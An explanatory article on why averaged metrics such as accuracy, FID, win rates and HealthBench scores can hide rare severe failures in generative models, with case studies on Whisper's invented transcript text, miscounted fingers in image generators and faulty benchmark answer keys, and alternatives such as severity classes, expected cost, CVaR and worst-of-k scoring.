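# Evaluating generative models whose average quality hides rare severe failures

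## How can a model be good on average and still fail badly?

A generative model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from many examples and produces new text, speech, images or video. Chatbots, image generators and many automatic transcription services run on such models. Developers and buyers mostly judge them by averages, such as the share of test questions a model gets right or the mean score its outputs receive. A model with a high average can still produce a few outputs that are far worse, such as a medical answer that includes a lethal dose or a transcript containing a threat that nobody spoke.

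An output of that kind is a *severe failure*, meaning that its harm is far larger than that of an ordinary mistake, by a criterion the evaluator fixed before testing. The *failure rate* is the probability that one output is a severe failure when the query (the question, recording or image description given to the model) comes from a stated population of queries. The rate depends on that population, so a chatbot's failure rate on homework questions is weak evidence of its rate on questions about poisons.

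### Sampling, and two sources of rare failure

Most generative models define a probability distribution over outputs, and each user sees a single random draw from it. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the query and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Image generators commonly start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture. The same model can therefore answer a question well a thousand times and dreadfully on the next draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero ("greedy" decoding), the software always picks the most probable token, so a tester doesn't see the rest of the distribution.

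A rare failure can come from an unusual query, one that the model handles badly more or less whenever it arrives. It can also come from an unlucky draw on a perfectly ordinary query. *Query-level risk* is the probability that one fixed query yields a severe failure when the model is sampled once, and the failure rate is the average of this risk over queries:

failure rate = sum over queries of (probability of the query × query-level risk)

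A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one query in a million fails every time, or that every query fails on average once per million responses. In the first case, a user with such a query gets a bad answer however often they retry, and an evaluator has to find one of these queries to see the failure. In the second, retrying nearly always helps, and an evaluator could in principle find a failure by sampling any query enough times.

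In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear with repeated sampling. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five openly available language models that had gone through safety training. With greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so two models that tied on the single-answer test differed by about 10 percentage points with repeated sampling. A program judged the answers, and its errors could inflate these rates. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find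 a "harmful" answer to most requests even if the model never gave one.

The evidence on unusual queries is clearer in speech recognition. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech models on audio that included audiobooks, courtrooms, medical consultations and air traffic control. The more the audio differed from the audiobook recordings used as the baseline, the more often the models produced text unrelated to what the speaker had said, with a reported correlation of 0.91.

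### Expected loss

Developers train a model by adjusting it to minimise expected loss. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on one example, and the expected loss is the average over examples, each weighted by how often it occurs. For a language model the usual loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text. If a fraction ε of examples belongs to some rare type, then

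expected loss = (1 − ε) × (average loss on common examples) + ε × (average loss on rare examples)

If ε is one in 100,000, an adjustment that raises the loss on the rare examples by 5, a large deterioration, adds only 0.00005 to the total. If the same adjustment lowers the loss on common examples by 0.0001, the total falls and training favours the adjustment. A model with unlimited capacity and data could avoid this trade-off by fitting both kinds of example, but real models have limited capacity, and some rare cases never occur in their training data. Drawing on their machine translation work at Microsoft, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) argue in *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* that the tails of data distributions are hard to model, so a system with high average performance can still fail catastrophically on particular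 inputs.

Training misses unlucky draws for a slightly different reason. Suppose that on an ordinary query a model gives dreadful outputs a total probability of one in a million and distributes the rest correctly. The penalty is −log(1 − 0.000001), or about 0.000001, whether those outputs are clumsy or dangerous. Developers usually follow this training with a stage that rewards outputs people rate highly, which can penalise dangerous outputs directly. But that stage also optimises an average, over the outputs the model produces during training, and an output with a probability of one in a million will rarely be among them.

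### Equal means

Suppose model A scores 0.900 on each of 10,000 answers, while model B scores 0.9009 on 9,990 answers and 0, a severe failure, on the other ten. Model B's mean is (9,990 × 0.9009) / 10,000 = 0.8999991, practically the same as model A's. Model B is slightly better on 99.9% of the answers, but only model B has severe failures. Someone who sees only the means can't tell which model has them, though a score that weighted errors by severity would separate the two. Checking a small sample of outputs probably wouldn't help either. A random sample of 100 of model B's answers has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten failures, and a sample without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

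Whether the ten failures matter depends on what they are and how many people use the model. At a failure rate of one in a million, a person who sends twenty queries a day would wait about 137 years, on average, for a severe failure. A billion queries would produce about 1,000 of them, and Angell and colleagues note that people already send language models billions of queries a day. A deployment that handles a million queries a day would average one failure a day, but if failures are independent, about 37% of days would pass without any. This is one reason a small deployment can look safe for a while.

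John Launchbury, then director of the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, described systems built on statistical learning as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" in his talk *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (Technica Curiosa, 2017; Lifeboat Foundation, 2017). His example was a captioning system that labeled a photograph of a small child holding a toothbrush "A young boy is holding a baseball bat."

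The idea predates the phrase. Prabhakar used the same caption in *Powerful But Limited*, an undated set of slides from her time as DARPA's director. C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017) quotes her 2016 remark that such systems go wrong "in ways that no human would ever be wrong". A silly caption harms nobody, so the example illustrates unreliability but not severity. The C4ISRNET article gives a severe example, in which software mistakes a rake for an AK-47 in a drone feed.

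### Invented speech in transcripts

The best-documented case concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022 and that was more accurate than its commercial competitors. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds each, of 437 people retelling fairy tales, describing pictures or talking about their lives. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group.

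The team ran every recording through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, expecting invented words to change between runs while words actually spoken stayed the same. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. In 187 recordings, 1.4% of the total, Whisper had added phrases or whole sentences with no basis in the audio. Output that is plausible in form but false, or unsupported by the input, is usually called *hallucination*. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added a "blood-soaked stroller". Another transcript described Cinderella dancing with the prince, followed by a message thanking the audience for watching.

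Over the two runs, 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of these as harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained false authority, such as a YouTuber's sign-off or a link to a website. The two runs produced roughly 26,000 transcripts in all, so about one in 220 was harmful. Apart from the invented text, the 312 transcripts were often highly accurate.

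Both sources of rare failure are visible in these numbers. If 187 recordings gave 312 bad transcripts in two runs, then 125 of them failed both times and 62 failed only once. Chance therefore affected the results, even though the team had left the temperature at its default of zero. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Whisper that probably explains this. When its confidence checks fail, the software switches to random sampling and raises the temperature. If OpenAI's hosted service did the same in 2023, it added randomness where the model was already doing badly. The team acknowledges that its method also undercounts inventions, because it missed any that were identical in both runs.

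How often Whisper invented text also depended on the recording. It did so in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's, a statistically significant difference. On average, 41% of an aphasia recording was silence or background noise, against 15% of a control recording, and recordings with a larger non-vocal share were more likely to contain invented text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, attributes this link to Whisper's design. The part that writes the transcript is a language model conditioned on the audio, and when the audio carries little information, it produces text that is likely in general.

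Training data do little to correct this. Zolkepli points out that developers cut speech corpora into segments that contain speech, so models trained on Whisper's transcripts are given almost no examples where the correct output is empty. He searched for obvious failures and found them in 0.41% of clips from a podcast and YouTube corpus that had been cut this way, and in 54.70% of clips from an uncut YouTube corpus. In the expected-loss formula, audio without speech is a rare case, with ε close to zero in training and much larger for some users.

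In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again, and it invented text in only 12. Some decline was expected because they had selected recordings on which Whisper had failed, but it had failed on two-thirds of them in both earlier runs, so chance alone does not explain the drop to 6%. The team credits an update to Whisper. They also found no comparable inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That inference was weak because they tested the other services only on recordings where Whisper had failed, and those services could easily fail on different ones.

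Later tests found evidence against this. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people annotate the output of seven speech recognisers (four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models) on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. These rates don't show how often the models invent text in ordinary use, because the team chose the clips on which the models disagreed most. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three other recognisers (Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR) on noise recordings for which the correct output was no text. They produced text for 25% to 29% of the files.

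Whisper still invents text when audio contains no speech, though the rate depends heavily on the audio and on what counts as output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the non-speech inputs. Zolkepli found that Whisper produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, and the rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output.

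*Calm-Whisper* (2025), one proposed fix, claims to cut invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. Zolkepli's best retrained version brought the room-tone figure down to 2.4%, but it still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings that contained no voice. He also found that a fix can go too far, since one retrained Whisper that produced much less text on noise returned nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech.

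### Recognising a failure

Every rate above depends on a person or program being able to recognize a failure. Transcription should be an easy case, since a person can listen to the recording and write down the right answer, and Barański and colleagues' annotators did agree closely with one another. Published results conflict on how well programs do. Atwany and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini as their judge and report that it agrees closely with people. Barański and colleagues gave the same model the correct transcripts and found that it caught 62.6% of Whisper's inventions, but about seven in ten of its detections were false.

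The test material may explain much of the difference. Atwany and colleagues compared their judge with people on transcripts that were mostly wrong, including some they had deliberately shuffled. In the earnings calls, by contrast, many inventions are a single stray "you" or "okay". Jasiński and colleagues' best detector for those calls used both the correct transcript and signals from inside Whisper, but it still missed about a third of the inventions.

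A transcript can at least be checked against the recording, but there is usually no single right essay, conversation or picture to compare an output with. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can define correct language or a realistic image precisely enough to check a single output against the definition.

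## Why do average scores and realism metrics miss rare severe errors?

Developers of image generators rarely have a correct image to compare each output with, so they mostly compare whole collections. They generate tens of thousands of images and compute one number for how much these differ from a collection of real photographs. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still describes it as a standard tool. FID reduces each collection to averages, so a few terrible images can have almost no effect on it.

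### How FID works

The software first passes every image through Inception-v3, a neural network whose developers trained it to sort photographs into categories. It ignores the category and keeps the output of a late layer, a list of 2,048 numbers called features. Each collection is now a cloud of points in a space with 2,048 dimensions. For each cloud the software computes the mean and the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A Gaussian (a bell curve, here in many dimensions) is completely determined by its mean and covariance, so this step amounts to fitting one Gaussian to each collection. FID is the squared distance between the two Gaussians:

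FID = ‖m_g − m_r‖² + Tr(C_g + C_r − 2(C_g C_r)^½)

m_g and C_g are the mean and covariance of the generated images, m_r and C_r are those of the real images, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images and kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". This discards everything else about the distribution's shape, including its tails.

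With a single feature, the formula becomes (m_g − m_r)² + (s_g − s_r)², where s is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in the real images, and a generator matches that distribution except that 0.1% of its images have a value of 5. The generated images then have a mean of 0.005 and a variance of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 25 − 0.005², or about 1.024, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.012. The squared distance rises from zero to about 0.00017.

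Suppose a second generator has no failures, but all its images are shifted by 0.05, perhaps because they are slightly too bright. Its squared distance is 0.05² = 0.0025, about fifteen times that of the first generator. An evaluator who chose by this score would pick the generator with the failures.

The effect also shrinks faster than the failure rate does:

| Share of generated images at 5 | Squared distance |
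|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.00017 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000017 |

Once failures are rare, making them ten times rarer cuts the squared distance about a hundredfold, because both terms square a quantity proportional to the failure rate. Failures can even improve an imperfect generator's score. If every image is shifted by −0.05, the squared distance is 0.0025. Moving 0.1% of those images to 5 brings the mean closer to zero and lowers the squared distance to about 0.0022.

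The result in this example depends on how far away the failures are. If the same 0.1% of images were 50 units away instead of 5, the squared distance would be about 0.76, so FID can detect a rare image that is very unlike the rest, such as a frame of static. But distance in feature space is a poor guide to harm. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that training a network for recognition makes its features insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, all of which people notice. A hand with six fingers is still recognisable as a hand, so its features may be close to those of an ordinary one.

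Recent papers have found FID misleading even for typical quality. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes how raising the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly a generator follows its text prompt, makes individual images match their prompts better but worsens FID. Lee and Pak (2026) argue in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that whether FID improves or worsens with such changes depends partly on the real images used for comparison, and that it is more likely to worsen when those images are widely dispersed. The best generators now get better FID scores than real photographs held back from the reference collection, though *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) notes that generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites several similar criticisms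 from 2020 to 2023, including a finding that FID underrates one family of generators on faces compared with human judgement.

### Precision, recall and scores for single images

A generator can produce unrealistic images, or realistic ones that cover only part of the variety in the real collection. FID combines both faults in one score, so researchers often report *precision* and *recall* as well. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region occupied by generated ones. A generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would have high precision and almost no recall.

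The software estimates the region of real images by drawing a ball around each one in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), for example, uses Inception features and k = 3. A generated image counts as realistic if it lies inside at least one ball. For recall, the software draws the balls around the generated images instead.

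Precision falls in proportion to the failure rate, which is better than FID, but the drop is still tiny. If 0.1% of images are failures and all of them land outside the region, precision drops by only 0.001. An image with an unusual background lowers precision as much as one with a disfigured face, and a failure that lands inside a ball doesn't lower it at all. One strange photograph among the real images can create a very large ball, since its nearest neighbours are far away. Generated images that have little in common with real ones may then fall inside that ball and count as realistic.

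However, the test behind precision gives a result for each image, so an evaluator can inspect the images that fail. By contrast, *M3-Score* (2026) notes that, for synthetic medical scans, a single FID value doesn't show which kind of fault a collection has or which images in it are usable. A score for each image lets the evaluator sort the outputs, inspect the worst and count how many have a particular fault. This helps only if the score responds to that fault and the evaluator inspects the lowest-scoring images instead of only averaging the scores.

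*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested how well twelve of these paired scores measure what they are meant to measure. Six were for fidelity (how realistic the outputs are) and six for diversity (how much of the real variety the outputs cover). FID was not included. The paper used 15 sanity checks on simple artificial data where the right behaviour was known. In one check, the real data formed two separate clusters and the synthetic data formed a single wide cluster covering both. In another, the two datasets lay on the surfaces of spheres of different sizes.

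All twelve scores failed many of the checks. Some checks had more than one pass criterion, so there were 30 criteria per score. The best score, density, met 18, and the other eleven met between 9 and 13. The team concluded that no current metric of this type can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

All twelve scores failed one check that is particularly relevant to rare errors. The real and synthetic data differed greatly in one dimension but were identical in many others, much like a picture that is right in nearly every respect but badly wrong in one. Most of these scores use straight-line distance, so the many matching dimensions hid the one that differed.

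The checks also favor scores that are robust to outliers. This is useful for summarizing typical quality, since a single odd data point shouldn't change the assessment of a whole collection. But a rare severe failure is also an outlier, so a score designed to discount outliers may well discount it.

Although real images look nothing like Gaussians and spheres, Räisä and colleagues argue that a score which fails in these simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show how often the scores mislead people in practice. Räisä and colleagues also accept that an imperfect metric can be very useful.

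### Wrong finger counts

A more direct test is to check whether FID tracks a fault that a program can count. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, which studies generators that start from random noise and remove it in steps. They trained models on three collections in which the number of objects obeyed a fixed rule. One had simple shapes and another had computer-rendered mugs, apples and clocks, with at most one object of each kind per image. The third had 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing five fingers. A generated image that broke the rule contained an error the model could not have copied from its training data.

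The team used two programs to check the hands. The first set aside images too blurred or deformed for counting, and the team recorded these as a separate type of failure. The second located the fingertips in the remaining images and flagged every hand that did not have exactly five. Three people checked 500 images. Compared with their judgements, the first program was more than 96% accurate and the second more than 99%. The second program missed some impossible hands, such as those with a duplicated thumb but five fingertips in total.

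Between 11% and 16% of the generated hands had the wrong number of fingers, depending on how the team sampled from the model. Error rates were 5% to 10% for the rendered objects and 0.6% to 4% for the shapes.

The paper calls the correlation between these errors and FID weak, though "inconsistent" might be more accurate. One measure of association, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for the rendered objects, 0.74 for the hands and 0.47 for hands from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large public image generator. The first two figures aren't low, but the linear correlation was positive for the objects and negative for the model trained on hands, where a better FID tended to go with more miscounted fingers. The correlations also come from only a few sampling settings. Blurred and deformed images, by contrast, correlated strongly with FID, with every correlation above 0.88.

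With one sampling method, going from 25 steps to 50 improved the FID of the hands from 24.48 to 23.42 and cut the share of blurred or deformed images from 9.33% to 7.22%, but the share with the wrong number of fingers rose from 14.48% to 15.99%. The team then trained a model to generate the outline of each hand along with the picture. At 50 steps, only 9.66% of this model's images had the wrong number of fingers, and fewer were deformed, but its FID was much worse, at 32.07, so a developer selecting by FID would have rejected it.

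Errors in 11% to 16% of images are not rare, and six-fingered hands rarely cause harm. But if FID doesn't reliably track an error in one image out of seven, it is very unlikely to track a similar error in one out of 100,000. The finger counter couldn't measure a rate that low either, because its own mistakes would outnumber the real failures.

### Where extra fingers might come from

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for why a model trained only on five-fingered hands would draw six fingers. Training data often form separate clusters, called modes, with nothing between them. At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates which direction leads towards more probable images. Halfway between two clusters, the correct direction switches abruptly from pointing towards one cluster to pointing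 towards the other. A neural network learns a smoothed version of this switch, so it doesn't push some samples strongly towards either cluster and they end up in the gap, which the paper calls *mode interpolation*.

The evidence is strongest for artificial data. The team trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some stray samples fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. More training data made them rarer, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 reduced the number between it and the second. When the team replaced the learned direction with the mathematically correct one, the stray samples disappeared, which is good evidence that the smoothing caused them. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

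FID and precision can also respond very differently to these stray samples. The numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. A sample at 2.5 never occurs in the data, but it is closer to the mean than a good sample at 3. A few such samples barely change the mean and variance, which FID compares, and may even lower the variance. Precision could catch them, because the balls around the real points are tiny and none of them reaches 2.5. With images, this works only if the features separate good ones from bad ones that clearly.

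The evidence for mode interpolation is weaker for images. A model trained on images with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon produced some with two squares, and about 5% of its images broke the rule in this way. The blending was not visible in the pixels, so the team inferred it from a two-dimensional map of the model's internal activity, on which the two-square images lay between two groups of normal ones. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

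Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands opening and closing, and it generated hands with missing or extra fingers. They link these errors to mode interpolation by analogy with the two squares. A blend of two hand poses could plausibly keep a finger from each, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened. One of Fu and colleagues' results also doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In Aithal and colleagues' clusters, using more denoising steps reduced the number of stray samples. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, increasing the steps from 25 to 100 also reduced errors for simple shapes but generally increased them for hands, though their slowest method, which used 1,000 steps, miscounted fingers least often.

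The proposed mechanism did lead to a useful score for single images. If a sample is stuck between clusters, the model's prediction of the finished image should keep changing late in the process, when it would normally have settled, so Aithal and colleagues measured how much it varied. On the artificial datasets, a cutoff on this score removed about 95% of the bad samples and kept at least 95% of the good ones. For hands, using roughly 130 images they had labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the bad images and kept 81% of the good ones. That would help where one hand in seven is wrong, but if one image in 10,000 were wrong, the same cutoff would discard about 2,400 good images for every bad one it removed.

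### Accuracy, win rates and wrong answer keys

Language model tests have clearer right answers, but developers average those results too. Suppose a model answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly. If 0.1% of its answers become severe failures, its expected accuracy drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. The choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. Accuracy also gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether it misspells a name or recommends a lethal dose.

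Win rates have the same defect. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If a model wins 55% of its ordinary comparisons and loses every time it produces a severe failure, then failures in 0.1% of answers lower its win rate from 55% to 54.945%. A loss counts the same whether the answer was catastrophic or slightly clumsy, because a win rate doesn't measure how much worse the judge found the losing answer.

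Errors in a test's answer key can also hide severe failures. Suppose the key is wrong for 200 of 10,000 questions. A perfect model would disagree with the key on those 200 and score 98.0%, while a model that also failed severely on ten others would score 97.9%. Someone would have to read all 210 apparent errors to find the ten severe failures, and few people do that when they already believe the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test.

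In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from fifteen widely used tests, many of which developers had stopped using because leading models scored so highly. They gave every question to several models and checked by hand each question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

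Researchers removed 26 questions from a sample of 300 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and corrected the answer to one more. Leading models were then scoring about 95% on GSM8K, so the share of faulty questions in the sample (9%) was higher than the models' apparent error rate (about 5%). One of the removed questions begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Samples from other tests were worse, and the researchers removed 86 of 250 questions from one on reading comprehension. The true number of faulty questions is probably higher, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models matched the answer key.

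Cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model on SVAMP, another set of maths problems, from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent errors had come from faults in the test. On GSM8K the average fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors were real mistakes on school arithmetic, which developers had tended to attribute to bad labels.

Some of these mistakes had a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had come out exact. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classes of 66 pupils, it correctly calculated 737, then added another bus as if there were a remainder. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time. On questions asking which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An average over mixed questions hides these failures because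 few of the questions have the form that triggers them.

The study tested models that were current in January 2025, and newer ones may well have stopped making these particular mistakes. But a faulty answer key limits the test equally for any model. Cleaning a test raises that limit, but the cleaned test can still be too small to catch rare failures. The cleaned GSM8K sample has 274 questions, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably not appear in a model's answers to them.

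### What averages are good for

Averages are easy to compute, and they respond well to widespread damage. Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and other distortions to photographs of faces, and FID rose steadily as the distortion increased. It also rose when they replaced some of the faces with unrelated pictures, though the smallest share they replaced was 25%. They could compute FID repeatedly during training, which would not be feasible with human judges. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* also argues for automated scores as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical. The close link between FID and deformed hands suggests that a change that blurs a tenth of a generator's images will usually show up in its FID.

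Averages can also give a rough ranking of models that is somewhat related to their reliability. On Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned text questions, more capable models tended to make fewer mistakes, with average error rates from 0.75% for OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting to 11.09% for Mistral Small. The average was less useful for predicting where a given model would make mistakes. OpenAI's o3-mini, also at its highest setting, had an average error rate of 3.18% and made at most two mistakes on each maths set, but got 35 of 164 questions wrong on one reading-comprehension set.

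## How should reliability be scored when some errors are far worse than others?

The simplest way to stop minor errors from hiding severe ones is to sort errors into severity classes before testing and report a failure rate for each class. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aircraft certification, in which regulators class hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set stricter limits for the worse ones. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, and an aircraft can't make up for missing it by having fewer minor faults.

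A single rate for all errors doesn't show how severe they are. When OpenAI launched a chatbot for clinicians in April 2026, it said physicians had rated 99.6% of its test responses safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. About one response in 250 did not get that rating, and the figure doesn't show whether those responses contained a wrong date or a dangerous dose.

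### Expected cost

Separate rates can leave two models hard to rank, because each may do better in a different class. *Expected cost* combines the rates into one number by giving each class a cost:

expected cost = sum over severity classes of (failure rate × cost of one failure)

Suppose model C makes errors of severity 1 in 2% of its outputs and no worse errors. Its expected severity per output is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Model D makes errors of severity 1 in 0.1% of its outputs and errors of severity 1,000 in 0.01%, so its expected severity per output is 0.001 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.101. Model D makes about one-eighteenth as many errors as model C, but its expected severity is about five times as high.

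Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, express the same quantity as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They note that severity is often heavy-tailed in AI systems that take actions, meaning most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Model D fits this pattern, with severe failures making up 9% of its errors and 99% of its expected harm.

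This makes expected cost hard to measure. A test of 1,000 outputs from model D has about a 90% chance of containing no severe failure, and the estimate will then be around 0.001. If the test contains one, the estimate jumps to about 1. Neither is close to the true value of 0.101, so an estimate of expected cost means little unless the evaluator also reports how many severe failures the test found.

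### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean penalty over a stated worst fraction of outputs. For the worst 1% of 100,000 outputs, an evaluator sorts the outputs by penalty and averages the 1,000 highest penalties. Model C's worst 1,000 outputs are all ordinary errors, so its CVaR is 1. Model D's would typically be 10 severe failures, 100 ordinary errors and 890 acceptable outputs, for a CVaR of (10 × 1,000 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 10.1.

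| Score | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with any error | 2% | 0.11% |
| Outputs with a severe failure | 0% | 0.01% |
| Expected cost | 0.02 | 0.101 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10.1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 |

CVaR can distinguish between models that have the same expected cost. A model that made ordinary errors in 10.1% of its outputs and no severe errors would match model D's expected cost of 0.101, but its CVaR for the worst 1% of outputs would be 1 instead of 10.1.

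If a model makes errors less often than the fraction chosen for CVaR, its CVaR is just the expected cost divided by that fraction, so it adds nothing to what the expected cost already shows. Model D's 10.1, for example, is 0.101 / 0.01. To see how bad the severe failures are, an evaluator has to choose a fraction about as small as the severe failure rate, which they usually don't know beforehand.

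A related measure, *value at risk*, is the smallest loss among the worst fraction of outputs, and it can be badly misleading here. At 1%, it is 1 for model C and 0 for model D, because fewer than 1% of model D's outputs contain any error.

### Repeated attempts

The scores above pool all outputs. An evaluator can also give a model the same query several times. *Worst-of-k* takes the lowest score among k outputs for each query and averages these minimums over the queries. This average stays level or falls as k grows, so worst-of-4 and worst-of-16 scores are not comparable.

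Worst-of-k scoring exposes fairly common failures better than very rare ones. If every query has a 0.01% chance of a severe failure per output, the chance of at least one in 16 outputs is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. If severe failures score 0 and everything else scores 0.6, the failures lower the average worst-of-16 score by only about 0.001. Taking the minimum keeps a failure in its own query's score, but averaging across queries then dilutes it.

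*All-k success* is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Suppose a model has a mean success rate of 90% and its attempts at each task are independent. If it has a 90% chance of success on every task, its all-eight success is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other, its all-eight success is 90%. Any other way of spreading the failures across tasks gives a figure between these two.

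Together, the mean and all-k success show whether failures come from particular tasks or from unlucky draws. Developers may be able to find a task that the model always fails and block it or send it to a person, whereas an unlucky draw could come on any task. But all-k success ignores severity, so a model could score 90% even if the task it always fails is advice about overdoses.

An unbiased estimate of all-k success from a few runs is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. If a model succeeds in nine runs out of ten on some task, this gives 20% for k = 8. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 0.9^8, or 43%, but this method overestimates the true value on average.

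### HealthBench

Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI applied worst-of-k to medical advice in *HealthBench* (2025), a test with 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI produced the conversations through synthetic generation and human adversarial testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and the test has about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

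The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a response should or shouldn't do and the points for each item. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a response meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria it meets, including negative points for undesirable behaviour, divided by the maximum positive points.

The rubric weights errors by severity, but points earned elsewhere can offset a severe error. Suppose a rubric offers 20 positive points. A response that earns 18 of them but loses 8 for a dangerous recommendation scores 0.5, the same as a harmless response that earns only 10.

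OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. TechRound reported that when OpenAI sampled 16 responses to the same question, the worst score could be a third lower than the average. For o3, that would mean a score of about 0.40, still above GPT-4o's average. Berger, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, cite the same drop as evidence that good averages hide dangerous weaknesses.

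The drop shows that quality varies a lot between responses, but a low-scoring response isn't necessarily dangerous. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a healthcare model built on Kimi-K2.6, examined why Kimi-K2.6 lost points on two newer or harder versions of the test. In most of its failures, Kimi-K2.6 left out something required, and in relatively few it was penalized for doing something wrong. If o3 was similar, much of its drop at worst-of-16 came from incomplete answers. Some omissions are severe, such as failing to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

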